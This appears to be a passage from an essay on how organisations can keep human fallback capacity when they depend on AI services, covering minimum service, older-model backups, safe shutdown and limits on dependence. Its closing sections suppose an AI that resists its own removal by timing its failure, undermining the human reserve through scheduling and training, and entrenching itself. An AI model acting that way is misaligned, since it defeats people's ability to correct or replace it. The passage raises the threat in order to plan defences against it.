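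This alarm misses narrow failures, though it works for broad ones. If the AI gave wrong answers in one chosen case in 1,000, the rate of disagreement would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. People are more likely to discover such a fault from evidence other than the answers, such as a log showing that the AI had opened files it did not need. An auditor who understands access records can therefore matter more than an expert in the task when deciding whether a reversal is needed.

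### Aiming for less than a full takeover

For a heavily used service, then, people usually cannot take over all the work. Organisations can still prepare to do less, and the simplest goal is a minimum service. The advice service could promise to handle only its 250 urgent cases, and the benefits office could promise flat payments to households on its list. A minimum service makes sense when most of the harm would fall on a few people whom staff can identify quickly. It is a poor plan when the harm comes from many small problems adding up, as when thousands of small delays stop a port.

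The service could also fall back on an older version of its AI, a simpler program or another company's system. If an older system could handle 60 percent of the advice service's cases acceptably, it would answer 30,000 a day, more than a hundred times what the 80 returning staff could manage. The staff could then spend their time on urgent cases that the older system can't handle.

An older or cheaper system can be much worse than its owner expects. First Proof notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI placed open models only about four months behind closed ones across general benchmarks. Yet the one open-model system in First Proof's October test solved none of the ten problems, at a cost of about $2,000. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra broke into the network on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. Thesis9 adds that more time or different instructions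 might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. General scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular fallback will be good enough. The organisation has to test the older system on its own cases, and again whenever the work changes.

An organization that relies on an older AI system as a backup has to keep it usable, with a stored copy, computers that can run it and staff who know how to switch over. A model that runs only on its maker's computers can become unavailable when the maker retires it. A separately built system is less likely to share the flaws of the AI it backs up than an earlier model from the same maker is. Simple software that follows written rules is the least capable option but the easiest for people to inspect.

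Some organisations only need to be able to stop operating safely. A few people can practise this often, and it gets no harder when AI exceeds human ability, since people can shut down a chemical plant without being able to run it as well as the AI did. But a shutdown protects only the plant and the people near it. If the plant makes most of a country's supply of a drug, patients need another source within weeks.

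The remaining option is to limit growth before others come to depend on it. An organisation that wants people to be able to cover a given share of demand can turn the earlier formula round:

largest safe growth = share who return × their productivity ÷ share of demand people must cover

If people must be able to carry 10 percent of the load, and 40 percent of staff would return at 70 percent productivity, volume can grow to only 2.8 times its former level, compared with 10 times if all staff stayed in practice and available. Preserved skill is therefore much more useful to an organisation that also limits its volume.

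Such a limit on use would deny people a useful service in every ordinary year, and a company that accepted it alone would lose customers to rivals. A limit on dependence is easier to defend. The advice service could answer 50,000 questions a day, while courts and hospitals agreed not to require its answers for any work that must be able to continue without it. A regulator could ask essential services to state how much demand they could meet without AI, and to announce when that figure falls.

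### A system that works against its own removal

Planners usually size a reserve by assuming that failures are independent. Suppose ten hospitals each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing their AI in any week. Two or more will lose it in the same week only about 0.4 percent of the time, so a shared team large enough to cover one hospital would suffice in more than 99 weeks out of 100.

If ten hospitals all use the same model and stop trusting it on the same day, they need ten backup teams. An ordinary software fault could cause this. A system that worked against its own removal would be worse, because it could wait for the week when the fewest backup staff were available. The hospitals would have to plan for that week instead of an average one.

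An AI system could also weaken the human reserve before it is needed. A system that schedules staff, marks their tests or writes their training cases has some influence over how many people are ready to take over and how ready they seem. It could also make itself harder to remove by becoming part of more processes. The system could do all this without being better than people at the task itself, but greater ability would make each step harder to notice.

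Proposals such as the Strategic Human Capacity Reserve have to plan for this case as well as for accidents. Adding people helps only up to a point, because even a reserve twice the size is vulnerable if it relies on the AI's own reports to learn when it is needed. Some of the money would be better spent on keeping the reserve out of the AI's reach, with separate staff lists and means of communication, and a way to cut the AI's power or access that does not depend on the AI.
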